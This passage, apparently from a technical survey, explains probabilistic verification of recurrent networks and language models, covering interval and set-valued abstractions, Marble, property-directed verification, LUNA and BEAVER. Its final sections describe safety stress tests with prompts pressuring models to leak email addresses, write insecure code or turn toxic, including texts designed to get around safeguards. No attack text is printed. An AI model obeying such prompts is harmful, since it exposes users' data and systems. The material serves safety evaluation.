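The method guarantees only upper bounds, partly because it treats a whole region as a failure if any state in it is a failure. The numbers of steps are typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours, most of which went into building the model.

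### Where the precision goes

Part of the loss comes from letting the adversary make a new choice at every step. In the one-cell counter, the worst case uses the error probability of $h_2$ three times in a row, as if the counter had been in $h_2$ from the start, which never happens in a real run.

Requiring the adversary to pick one value and keep it would be unsound, because the hidden state moves around inside the cell. Consider the event that no error occurs in the first two steps but one occurs by the tenth. Its true probability is 0.95, since an error in the first two steps is impossible. If the error probability were the same at every step, the event's probability would be at most 0.54.

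A second loss occurs because each interval concerns only one next cell. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give an example with six cells in a row and noise that falls into one of five equally likely ranges. From the first cell, noise in range $i$ leads to cell $i$ or $i+1$. No noise range is certain to lead to a particular cell, so the lower bounds are all 0. The upper bounds are $1/5$ for cells 1 and 6 and $2/5$ for the others. These intervals allow the adversary to give cell 1 a probability of $1/5$ and cells 2 and 3 a probability of $2/5$ each, which leaves nothing for cells 5 and 6. But noise in range 5 always leads to cell 5 or 6, so their combined probability must be at least $1/5$.

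Their remedy is a set-valued MDP. Chance first picks the noise range $c$ with its known probability $P(c)$, and the adversary then picks a cell from the set $q_c$ that this range can reach. The lower bound becomes

$$\underline{v}_k(A) = \sum_{c} P(c) \min_{B \in q_c} \underline{v}_{k-1}(B).$$

Suppose the six cells have the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The interval model gives 0.24 to 0.76, and the set-valued model gives 0.4 to 0.6. Gracia and Lahijanian also define a multi-interval MDP, which adds bounds on the total probability of groups of cells. It is tighter than an interval MDP but requires solving a linear program for every update. They prove that the set-valued model is at least as tight as the other two when all three use the same cells and noise ranges.

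The next table gives the average gap between the upper and lower bounds in some of the experiments. The first two rows are for a simple vehicle with three state variables, and the others are for temperature control in two to four rooms.

| System | Cells | Noise ranges | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 |
| Vehicle | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 |
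| Two rooms | 145 | 17 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Three rooms | 1,729 | 65 | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

For four rooms, the set-valued model took 6.8 minutes to compute the bounds and the interval model took 1.1 minutes. The multi-interval model took 110 minutes and still had a gap of 0.102. All these guarantees assume that the noise at each step is independent of the past and that its distribution is known.

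The set-valued scheme applies directly to a recurrent network whose tokens are independent and have known probabilities. Each token corresponds to a noise range, and $q_c$ contains the cells that the nondeterministic abstraction allows after that token. If each token sends each cell into a single cell, the adversary has no choice and the model is exact. For the counter, however, the set-valued model gives the same bounds as the intervals, because each cell has only two possible successors.

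Exact intervals can be tighter than the bounds from the set-valued model. In an earlier example, a cell contained two hidden states. Token 0 led to $A$ and token 1 to $B$ from one state, and the reverse from the other. If the tokens are equally likely, the exact interval for $A$ is the single number $1/2$. The set-valued model allows either token to lead to either cell, so its probability of reaching $A$ can be anything from 0 to 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares models built from the same information about which cells each noise range can reach.

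None of these models avoids the growth in the number of cells. The temperature experiments divide each room's range into 12 parts, so $n$ rooms need $12^n$ cells, plus one for everything outside the grid. Ten rooms would need about 62 billion cells.

### Intervals learned from data

Every method so far requires the probabilities of the inputs or the noise. If these are unknown, we can estimate them from samples, but the result must hold for every state in a cell, not only the recorded ones. Confidence bounds that assume a Markov chain don't guarantee this, as we saw with the counter.

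Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, remove the differences within a cell by design. They consider systems such as drones, with known linear equations and noise of unknown distribution:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + q_k + w_k.$$

Here $u_k$ is the control input, $q_k$ is a known disturbance and $w_k$ is the noise. Each action has a target point $d$. From any state in the cell, the controller computes the input that would take the system to $d$ if there were no noise. The next state is therefore $d + w_k$ for every starting state in the cell, so all these states have the same transition probabilities for that action and there is no aggregation error.

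An action is available in a cell only if the controller can reach the target from every state in that cell. A drone with one control input can't set both its position and velocity in a single step, as reaching the target requires, so the method treats two steps as one.

Only the sampling error remains. The method draws $N$ samples of the noise, adds them to each target point and counts how many land in each cell. It uses the same samples for every cell and action. Each count gives an interval that contains the true probability with confidence $1 - \beta$. The chance that any interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, which is at most $0.001$ with 1,000 cells, 1,000 actions and $\beta = 10^{-9}$. If the resulting bounds are too wide to settle the question, the method draws more samples, which shrinks every interval towards a single true value, unlike the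 interval for the counter's "running" cell.

The guarantee holds at the chosen confidence level, provided that the linear equations are correct and the noise is independent and has the same distribution at every step. It also depends on an assumption by Badings and colleagues, who set the probability of reaching a cell to zero if no sample lands in it. With 1,000 samples and $\beta = 10^{-9}$, their formula would give an upper bound of 0.028 instead. A rare jump into an unsafe cell could therefore be missing from the model, just as the alarm was missing from the chain estimated from nine-toss recordings.

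An ordinary recurrent network has no control input that could cancel the differences between states in a cell. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that two states at distance $r$ move to states at most $Lr$ apart under the same noise and control input. If a recorded step goes from $x$ to $x^+$, then under the same noise any other state $y$ in the cell would have moved to a point within $L\|y - x\|$ of $x^+$. Each recorded step therefore gives a ball around $x^+$ that contains the next states of the whole cell under that noise.

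The share of balls entirely inside cell $B$ estimates a lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the share that touch $B$ estimates an upper bound. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, then accounts for sampling error in both shares.

In the alarm network, this method accounts for the alarm missing from the recordings. The update halves distances, so $L = 1/2$. Suppose a nine-toss recording contains a step from $3/4$ to $7/8$. The state $3/4$ is at most $1/4$ from any other state in "middle", so the ball around $7/8$ has radius $1/8$. It runs from $3/4$ to 1 and touches "alarm". The same is true of every recorded step from "middle" with input 1. If 500 of 1,000 recorded steps from "middle" have input 1, the upper bound on the probability of moving from "middle" to "alarm" is about 0.53, and the lower bound is 0. The true probability ranges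 from 0 to $1/2$ over the cell, so the interval covers it even though no recording contains an alarm.

The method needs a large amount of data. Nazeri and colleagues tested it on a car with two state variables, using 144 cells, 121 control inputs and 200 million recorded steps. Building the model took 72 minutes. Without subdividing the cells, the balls were so large that the bounds were uninformative. Dividing each cell into nine parts and combining their intervals gave informative bounds, with about 1,300 samples for each combination of part and control input. The cells of an estimated chain would give much worse bounds, because they leave most directions unconstrained.

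Bahmani and colleagues describe both ways to build an interval model from data. With enough samples, the method for linear systems gives stable models, while the Lipschitz method can give unstable ones, because a ball may touch cells that no sample enters. Their experiments use stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions.

The Lipschitz guarantee fails if the assumed constant is too small. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that several recent methods need such a constant. It describes a way to estimate the constant, but the resulting upper bounds are guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. The requirement matters in practice because tools for this kind of abstraction are starting to appear, such as *DARSY* (2026), which is for stochastic systems with unknown dynamics.

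The constant $L$ is easier to find for a recurrent network whose weights we have. ReLU never increases distances, so the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector is a valid $L$. We can also do without $L$, because the counting argument works with any set that contains all possible next states of the cell. For each sampled token, we can use the weights to compute a box around those states, as in a nondeterministic abstraction. We then count how many boxes lie inside each cell and how many touch it. The resulting intervals hold with the chosen confidence even if the token probabilities are unknown, provided that the sampled tokens are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the network's input tokens in use follow the same distribution.

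## Both approaches tried on the same recurrent networks

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares an estimated model with the sound verifier POPQORN on the same LSTM. The group, which earlier developed DeepStellar, built a tool also called Marble that estimates how likely a network is to keep its output when a synonym replaces one word.

### How Marble scores a word

Marble first runs the training data through the network and records the hidden states. At each recorded step, it replaces the word with randomly chosen synonyms and measures the step's robustness as the share of replacements that leave the output unchanged. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, point in nearly the same direction. This rule gave 3,572 groups of synonyms.

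Testing many replacements for every word of every new sentence would be slow, so Marble groups the hidden states into cells. For each pair of cell and synonym group, it stores the average robustness of the recorded steps. To score a word in a new sentence, it finds the cell of the hidden state just before that word and looks up the average.

Marble also counts how often each cell follows another after each synonym group. These frequencies make the model a Markov decision process, with the synonym groups as actions, and can be used to score the effect a replacement has several words later. The published experiments appear to use only the score for the immediate output, which doesn't depend on the transition frequencies. As with DeepStellar's detector, the results therefore provide little evidence about whether those frequencies are accurate.

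### What the average hides

In Du and colleagues' worked example, a network reads film reviews and outputs 0 for negative or 1 for positive. One cell contains three recorded hidden states, and the next word is "the", "that" or "this". The replacement is one of these three words, chosen with equal probability, so the word sometimes stays the same.

| Hidden state | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
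|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average stored for the cell | 4/9 | 5/9 |

Suppose the original word gives output 1 in all three cases. From the third hidden state, the network keeps that output only a third of the time, but Marble's score is 5/9, which is not the robustness of any of the three states.

Marble reduces this error by splitting cells. It measures how far the individual distributions are from the average, using the mean squared error:

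$$\frac13\left(\frac{2}{81} + \frac{2}{81} + \frac{8}{81}\right) = \frac{4}{81}.$$

The threshold in the example is $1/27$, or $3/81$, so the cell has to be split. K-means separates the third distribution from the other two, and a classifier then finds a boundary between the corresponding hidden states. After the split, the averages are exact for all three. Marble starts with a single cell and keeps splitting until every combination of cell and synonym group is below the threshold. Du and colleagues prove that no split increases the error on the recorded data.

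A cell can have a small mean squared error and still contain a rare hidden state with low robustness. Suppose a cell contains 99 recorded states with robustness 1 and one with robustness 1/3. The average is 0.993 and the mean squared error is about 0.009, well below $1/27$, so Marble doesn't split the cell. A sound score would have to be at most 1/3, and possibly lower, because it would also have to hold for the cell's unrecorded hidden states.

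It's unclear how strict the splitting was in the experiments. By the published definition, the mean squared error is always below 1, so a threshold of 1.0 should never cause a split. But the models built with that threshold have hundreds or thousands of cells, so the implementation must have measured the error on a different scale.

### Speed and attacks

The comparison with POPQORN used an LSTM that sorts short questions by topic with 83.3% accuracy. POPQORN computes a certified radius for each word, and no change to the word's vector smaller than that radius can alter the classification. It took an average of 52.8 minutes per sentence and finished only 42 of about 8,000 test sentences within a 12-hour limit. Marble took 0.03 seconds per sentence, after about a minute and a half refining its model. POPQORN couldn't handle the larger LSTMs trained on toxic comments and film reviews.

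POPQORN's time depends on the hardware and the network. In Ko and colleagues' own tests, 1,000 images of handwritten digits took four hours with four slices per image and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors. Later sound verifiers are faster. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN is at least 19 times as fast as POPQORN, and the faster version of PROVER was 33 times as fast on digits. If that factor of 33 held here, PROVER would take about 1.6 minutes per sentence, still some 3,000 times as long as Marble takes.

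To compare the tools' accuracy, Du and colleagues took each of the 42 sentences, replaced the word that each tool rated least robust with a random synonym, and checked whether the classification changed. They then did the same for the word rated most robust.

| Choice of word | Success on the least robust word | Success on the most robust word |
|---|---|---|
| Marble | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| POPQORN | 14.9% | 10.0% |
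| Random word | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Marble's figures are averages over six versions of its model, all of which did better than POPQORN on both tests. But 42 sentences is a small sample. In one round of attacks, 20.1% is about 8.4 sentences and 14.9% is about 6.3, a gap of about two. The researchers repeated the attacks 100 times, which averages out the randomness in picking synonyms but not in which sentences POPQORN finished. They report that the differences are statistically significant, but warn that the comparison with POPQORN may not be, because of the small sample.

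### Why the attack test favours Marble

The attack replaces a word with a random synonym, which is almost exactly the event whose probability Marble estimates. POPQORN's radius covers every small change to a word's vector, whether or not the new vector belongs to a synonym, or even to a word.

The attack test uses only the order of the certified radii, not what they guarantee. Suppose one word has a radius of 0.3 and its only synonym is at distance 0.2, while another has a radius of 0.5 and synonyms at distance 2. The first word ranks as less robust, even though swapping it for its synonym is provably harmless. The second word's radius guarantees nothing about its synonyms, because they lie outside it.

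The order is also an unreliable ranking because each radius is only a lower limit on the smallest harmful change. A word may have a small radius because the network is sensitive to it or because the bounds are loose there. Both Ko and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues found smaller certified changes at early steps than at late ones, and bounds on early inputs can lose precision over more steps. Still, Ko and colleagues suggested using the radii to find important words. For example, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest radii in one of their questions about a location.

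The results support using Marble to decide which words to test first, but its scores are not a substitute for a certificate. Attacks on the words that Marble rated most robust still changed the classification 4.2% of the time, and a certificate covering the same synonyms would have to rule out every such change.

Some sound methods address synonyms directly. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put a box around the vectors of all the allowed substitutes for each word and propagate the boxes through the network. A certificate then covers every combination of substitutions, whereas Marble considers one word at a time. The film reviews in their tests had a median of $10^{31}$ possible variants, too many to test individually.

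Their method needs networks trained to keep the boxes small. With that training, the best film-review classifier was still right on 75% of reviews after an attacker had searched for harmful substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training. But when Xie and Alanwar tried training of this kind on an LSTM, the network ended up giving every review the same label. Marble, by contrast, can score a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

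### Steps missing from Marble's model

Du and colleagues also measured how many transitions in the test data were absent from Marble's model. The table shows the LSTM results for the strictest and loosest of the three published thresholds.

| Data | Threshold | Cells | Transitions in the model | Missing transitions on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.3 | 1,158 | 136,100 | 45.3% |
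| Questions | 1.0 | 447 | 110,649 | 33.3% |
| Toxic comments | 0.3 | 3,577 | 859,443 | 13.7% |
| Toxic comments | 1.0 | 973 | 604,829 | 8.3% |
| Film reviews | 0.3 | 13,494 | 4,075,323 | 25.2% |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 3,541 | 3,437,900 | 16.8% |

Even the best of these models would rarely contain every step of a new text. Toxic comments average 55 words. If each step had an independent 8.3% chance of being missing from the model, fewer than 1% of comments that long would have all their steps in it. The test texts were also ordinary ones, not chosen to lead the network into unusual states.

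Smaller cells made the robustness scores slightly more accurate but increased the number of missing transitions, because the same recordings had to cover more combinations. Refining a nondeterministic abstraction, by contrast, never loses a transition that the network can make.

Missing transitions matter little for ranking words by their immediate effect, but they would make Marble's model unsafe for model checking.

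### An automaton that proposes failures

An incomplete model can still help find failures if each suspected one is checked on the network itself. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a method based on this idea, and Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) describe it with further experiments in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*.

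The method uses only the network's outputs and doesn't divide the hidden states into cells, so it avoids the exponential growth in computation that *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises in methods that do. It assumes that the network accepts or rejects strings over a finite alphabet and that the specification is a finite automaton. The network should accept only strings that the specification allows. For example, the specification for a network that recognises XML documents might require a closing tag somewhere after every opening tag.

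Let $R$ be the set of strings the network accepts and $A$ the set the specification allows. The method uses L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from the classifications of strings that the algorithm chooses. Here the network classifies them. Once L* has a consistent set of classifications, it proposes an automaton that accepts some set of strings $H$. The method then makes two checks.

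First, a model checker looks for a string that $H$ accepts and the specification forbids. If it finds one, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it, the failure is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, $H$ is wrong, and L* uses the string to correct it.

If $H$ contains no forbidden string, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. It returns any such string to L*. If a large enough sample contains none, the network passes.

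The first check resembles refinement driven by spurious counterexamples, but the learned automaton might not cover everything the network can do. Finding no more counterexamples therefore doesn't prove that the network is correct.

### Certain failures and statistical passes

A failure found this way is certain because the network has accepted the forbidden string, even if the automaton that produced it was inaccurate.

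The same check works for failures suggested by an estimated Markov chain, but a path through a chain is a sequence of cells, so one first has to find inputs that might produce it. For the counter from the earlier sections, three forward tokens reproduce the one-cell chain's three-step failure, but no single token reproduces its one-step failure.

A pass depends on the random strings. When the network passes, $H$ lies inside $A$, so any string that the network wrongly accepts is also outside $H$. This gives

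$$\mathbb{P}(R \setminus A) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(R \setminus H) \;<\; \varepsilon,$$

where $R \setminus A$ is the set of strings in $R$ but not in $A$. The second inequality comes from the sample and holds with a chosen confidence $1-\gamma$. A pass therefore means that a random string is a failure with probability below $\varepsilon$. It doesn't mean that there are no failures.

The alarm network shows the difference. Suppose it accepts a string if the alarm is on at the end, and the specification forbids it from accepting any. Each random string is a series of fair coin tosses, with a fixed chance of stopping before each toss and an average length of 20. A string is a failure if it ends in ten 1s, which has a probability of about 0.0006. L* probably begins with an automaton that accepts nothing, since the network rejects all short strings. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.05$,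 the first random check uses about 3,700 strings, and there is an 11% chance that none of them sets off the alarm, in which case the network passes. It is true that fewer than one random string in 1,000 is a failure, but anyone can set off the alarm by typing ten 1s.

If the sample contains an alarm, L* can use it to learn the eleven-state automaton that counts 1s. The model checker then finds the string of ten 1s, and running the network on that string confirms the failure.

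*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a similar method that directly learns an automaton for the network's violations of the requirement. If the learned automaton accepts any strings, the network certainly violates the requirement. If it accepts none, the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

### Comparison with sampling and with checking the automaton alone

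Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 LSTMs they had trained to imitate random automata with up to 30 states. They tested 138 specifications, with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per test. Plain sampling runs the network on random strings and compares its outputs with the specification. The "automaton alone" method first learns an approximation of the network, then checks it.

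| Method | Average time | Specifications with a failure found | Average length of the failing string | Average number of strings given to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Automaton alone | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking the automaton alone was slow because this method builds an automaton meant to approximate the whole network before checking the specification. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, which stops as soon as it confirms a failure.

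Plain sampling found the most failures, 122, and all of them are real because it tests the network directly. The property-directed method therefore either passed or ran out of time on at least 13 specifications that the network violates. However, the property-directed method was faster and found much shorter failing strings, which are easier to understand.

The automaton can also show that a failure belongs to a family. One failing string was *abcee*, in which the letters *abce* formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found families of this kind for 81 of the 109 failures. Here too, they used the automaton only to find candidate strings, and ran the network on them to confirm the failures.

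The number of failures depended heavily on how the strings were chosen. In a separate test with a limit of five minutes, drawing letters at random led to 94 failures, generating strings from the learned automaton led to 109, and searching for strings close to the network's decision boundary led to 30. The bound $\varepsilon$ applies only to the distribution the strings came from, so a pass based on strings from the automaton gives little information about how often the network fails on strings from another source.

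Another test used seven LSTMs that recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing a disease. The training data came from records of who met whom in places such as a hospital and a school. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on data similar to their training data, but the property-directed method found a failure in every one, in 0.4 seconds on average. Each failing string had only two people, which shows that the network had accepted a contact that never took place. Plain sampling was about as fast, but its failing strings averaged 13 people, and one had 71. The training sequences contained 5 to 15 people, so the two-person failures were shorter than any of these.

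Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used the method to test robustness to small changes in strings. On two simple languages, it took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 for plain sampling. Both methods passed every network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this certification, but with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a pass allows up to 1% of the randomly drawn variants to fail. For a film review with $10^{31}$ equally likely variants, up to $10^{29}$ could fail, while a certificate from Jia and colleagues' method allows no failures.

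## Estimates and guaranteed bounds for language models

A language model that writes text by random sampling is a Markov chain, without clustering or approximation, if the state is the whole text in its context window (the tokens the model can take into account at once). *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window.

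### The exact chain and its size

When the model draws a token, the chain moves to the current text plus that token. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. As long as the weights and temperature stay fixed, the current text determines all the probabilities, so the Markov property holds exactly. Each text has its own state, so there is no aggregation error.

With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, there are $T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$ states, which is roughly $T^K$. For two tokens and a window of three, that makes $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer of this size and found its full transition matrix by giving it every possible text. For 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of states is about

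$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

A window of 100,000 tokens would raise the exponent to about 470,000. Each state has at most 50,000 successors, so almost all transition probabilities are zero, but there are still far too many non-zero ones to list. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the 2020 model GPT-3 has about $10^{9632}$ non-zero entries, while its training text had $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.

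They also prove that the chain has a unique long-run distribution. After $n$ steps, each probability is within $(1-2\epsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$ of its long-run value, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. They illustrate the bound with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. But in the example above, the probabilities of about $10^{4699}$ possible windows must sum to one, so the smallest can't exceed about $10^{-4699}$. With $\epsilon$ this small, the bound stays close to 1 for any text a computer could generate.

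To get usable answers from the exact chain, one has to merge texts into cells or explore only part of it.

### LUNA merges states and counts

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the clustering method used for recurrent networks to language models. Llama-7b, an open model with 32 layers, produces 4,096 numbers per layer for each token, or 131,072 in total. LUNA reduces these to 3, 5 or 10 directions before dividing the space with a grid, or to between 512 and 2,048 before running a clustering algorithm that produces 200 to 600 cells. It then counts transitions between cells.

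Error may also arise before the vectors are clustered, because their sequence need not be a Markov chain. In a transformer, unlike in a recurrent network, a new token's vectors depend directly on those of earlier tokens in the window as well as the latest token's. The latest token's 131,072 numbers may not contain all the information in those earlier vectors.

LUNA uses the finished chain to score texts. To detect false answers, it gives each cell the average truthfulness of the recorded answers that passed through it, then averages these values over the cells that a new answer visits. To detect unusual or adversarial inputs, it averages the transition probabilities along the text's path.

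Song and colleagues tested these scores only as detectors. The texts to detect included false answers, faulty code, adversarial inputs and sentences rewritten in a different style, such as Shakespeare's. They tried up to 180 settings on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The average AUROC for each combination of task and model was between 0.55 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. The best single result was 0.90, on a set of programming problems.

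The averages are somewhat inflated, because they include only settings in which normal and abnormal texts had significantly different transition probabilities. These made up 20% to 64% of the settings, depending on the task. One of the better detectors of adversarial inputs used a grid of $10^{10}$ cells on a dataset of 11,484 texts, so nearly all the cells must have been empty. Such a detector may mostly measure whether a transition is new, which doesn't require accurate probabilities.

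LUNA does not bound the difference between the chain's probability for an event and the language model's own. It also does not ensure that the chain contains every transition the model can make. Song and colleagues leave certification out of scope because of the computation and data that language models require.

### BEAVER explores a tree of prefixes

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds without merging any texts. It takes one prompt and a rule that every complete response either satisfies or violates, and bounds the probability $P$ that the model's response satisfies the rule.

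BEAVER builds a tree of possible beginnings of the response, called prefixes. One call to the model on a prefix gives the probability of every next token, and each token becomes a new branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the prefix at its end. Some leaves of the tree are known to satisfy the rule, some are known to violate it, and the rest are undecided. If $S$ is the total probability of the satisfying leaves and $U$ that of the undecided ones, then

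$$S \le P \le S + U.$$

The lower bound counts every undecided leaf as a violation, and the upper bound counts every one as a success.

For example, suppose a response must not reveal the code 4711, and that the tree has three leaves after a few calls:

| Leaf | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "No", complete | 0.6 | satisfies the rule |
| "4711" | 0.1 | violates it, whatever follows |
| "Sorry", may continue | 0.3 | undecided |

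So $P$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. BEAVER then calls the model on "Sorry". Suppose the response ends there with probability 0.8 and continues with "but" otherwise. The complete response "Sorry" adds $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ to the lower bound, which rises to 0.84. "Sorry but" is undecided and has probability 0.06. If the next call gives "4711" a probability of 0.5, then 0.03 of this becomes a violation, and the upper bound falls to 0.87. The bounds can only narrow, because each call divides an undecided leaf's probability among its branches, and a decided branch stays decided.

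The tree is a simple kind of interval Markov model. Every explored prefix has its own state with exact transition probabilities, and the probability of success from each undecided leaf is known only to lie between 0 and 1.

### Which rules BEAVER can check

The first version, from December 2025, was designed for rules under which a violation is permanent, such as "The response contains no leaked address." The rule "The response is a complete date" doesn't qualify, because "2024" violates it but the longer text "2024-10-15" satisfies it. One can often change a rule like this into a suitable one, here by requiring that the text can still become a date.

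A later revision accepts any rule that a program can decide for complete responses. It rejects an unfinished prefix only if no continuation can fix the violation, and rejecting these prefixes early reduces the number of calls. In a toy example from Suresh and colleagues, a model suggests computer commands, some of which are forbidden. Rejecting forbidden commands immediately, instead of waiting for complete responses, reduces the number of calls from eight to five and the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83.

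The program can itself be a neural network, provided that it always gives the same output for the same text. In one task, a classifier called Detoxify labels each response as toxic or non-toxic. The bounds are guaranteed only for Detoxify's labels, so a toxic response that it misses counts as a success.

### Interval widths and model calls

In the first version's main test, the model had to answer each of 100 mathematical word problems with a correct formula of at most 32 tokens. Each method could make up to 100 calls per problem. The table gives average bounds on the probability of a correct answer. The sampling method draws whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This is also sound, but it wastes calls on repeated responses.

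| Model | Parameters | Sampling | Calls | BEAVER | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.341 to 0.433 | 49 | 0.343 to 0.356 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0.356 to 0.704 | 85 | 0.395 to 0.439 | 52 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 0.384 to 0.541 | 73 | 0.404 to 0.426 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.430 to 0.552 | 60 | 0.435 to 0.454 | 33 |

BEAVER's intervals prove that Qwen3-4B has the lowest average of the four models on these problems and that Llama-3.3-70B beats Qwen3-30B-A3B. Suresh and colleagues rank all four by their lower bounds, but the interval for Qwen2.5-14B overlaps those of both larger models, so its place in the ranking is unproved.

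The revision adds a fifth model, Gemma-3-12B, and tests prompts that pressure a model to leak an email address, write insecure code or finish a sentence in a toxic way. BEAVER repeatedly explores the most probable undecided prefix and stops when no undecided prefix has a probability above a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the email task took only 15 to 26 calls per prompt, and the bounds were on average 0.004 to 0.043 apart, depending on the model. The other tasks were harder. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per task. A prompt is "open" if the bounds don't determine whether the model satisfies the rule with probability at least 0.9.

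| Task | Tolerance | Average width | Average calls | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 176 |
| Secure code | 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 143 |
| Secure code | 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 0.268 | 82 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 0.224 | 561 | 103 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 0.178 | 4,068 | 95 |

The number of calls equals the number of unfinished prefixes whose probability exceeds the tolerance. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method starting with an empty tree and exploring one prefix per call can reach the tolerance in fewer calls. An email address has few likely versions, but a line of code or the end of a sentence can have very many.

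The tolerance limits the probability of each undecided prefix but not their total probability. If each token is one of two equally likely words and the tolerance is 0.001, BEAVER stops after 1,023 calls, when the tree contains 1,024 ten-token prefixes, each with a probability just below 0.001. If none of them is decided, the bounds are still 0 and 1. Refusals cause a milder version of this problem because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways.

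Longer responses have even more variants, and the experiments capped responses at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for code and toxicity. The guarantee doesn't cover violations beyond those limits. Each bound also applies to only one prompt and one way of sampling, since changing the temperature changes every probability in the tree.

Rounding matters here too. Suresh and colleagues note that the server returned slightly different probabilities between runs, which may have changed the verdict on a prompt or two. The guarantee strictly applies only to the probabilities returned in one run.

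The computation is practical for short responses. With 32 prompts running at once, each prompt took an average of 3.5 seconds for email addresses and 133 seconds for code. Llama-3.3-70B ran on two H100 GPUs, and each of the other models ran on one.

### Certificates from whole outputs

A simpler method is to run the model many times and count the failures. As with whole runs of the counter, this needs no Markov assumption, and it works for outputs of any length, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

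The Clopper–Pearson interval then bounds the failure rate. If none of $n$ outputs fails, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

at confidence level $1 - \alpha$. With 1,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the upper end is about 0.0037. Getting it below one in a million takes about 3.7 million outputs without a failure.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to repeated answers to a single prompt. The paper focuses mainly on the lower end of the interval, which is 0 unless sampling produces a failure. In its example, sampling produced no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

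To get a better lower bound, they explore part of the tree of possible responses and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. They choose branches using a direction in the network's internal vectors that is associated with harmful responses. A badly chosen direction makes the search less efficient, but the sum is still a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, given the definition of harm, because it uses the model's own probabilities. It can't show that a prompt is safe, because there is no upper bound.

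Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task, counting a prompt as risky if its violation probability was above 0.1. BEAVER proved more prompts risky for both models they tested. On code, the counts were 19 against 12 for one model and 18 against 13 for the other. On toxicity, they were 8 against 6 and 47 against 20. However, Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer harms, which this comparison doesn't measure.

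Sampling can also cover many prompts if each draw picks a prompt at random from a distribution before generating an output. The interval then bounds the average failure rate over that distribution, so it can't rule out a rare prompt that always causes a failure. The same is true of a pass from the property-directed method.

BEAVER can also be combined with sampling. Suresh and colleagues drew 300 code prompts at random from 4,096 combinations of a coding request and a text designed to get around the model's safeguards. BEAVER proved 103 of them risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 40% for the share of all combinations that BEAVER would prove risky. The lower end also holds for the share that are actually risky, but the upper end doesn't, because BEAVER left another 143 prompts undecided. If all of those were risky, the upper end would be about 86%.

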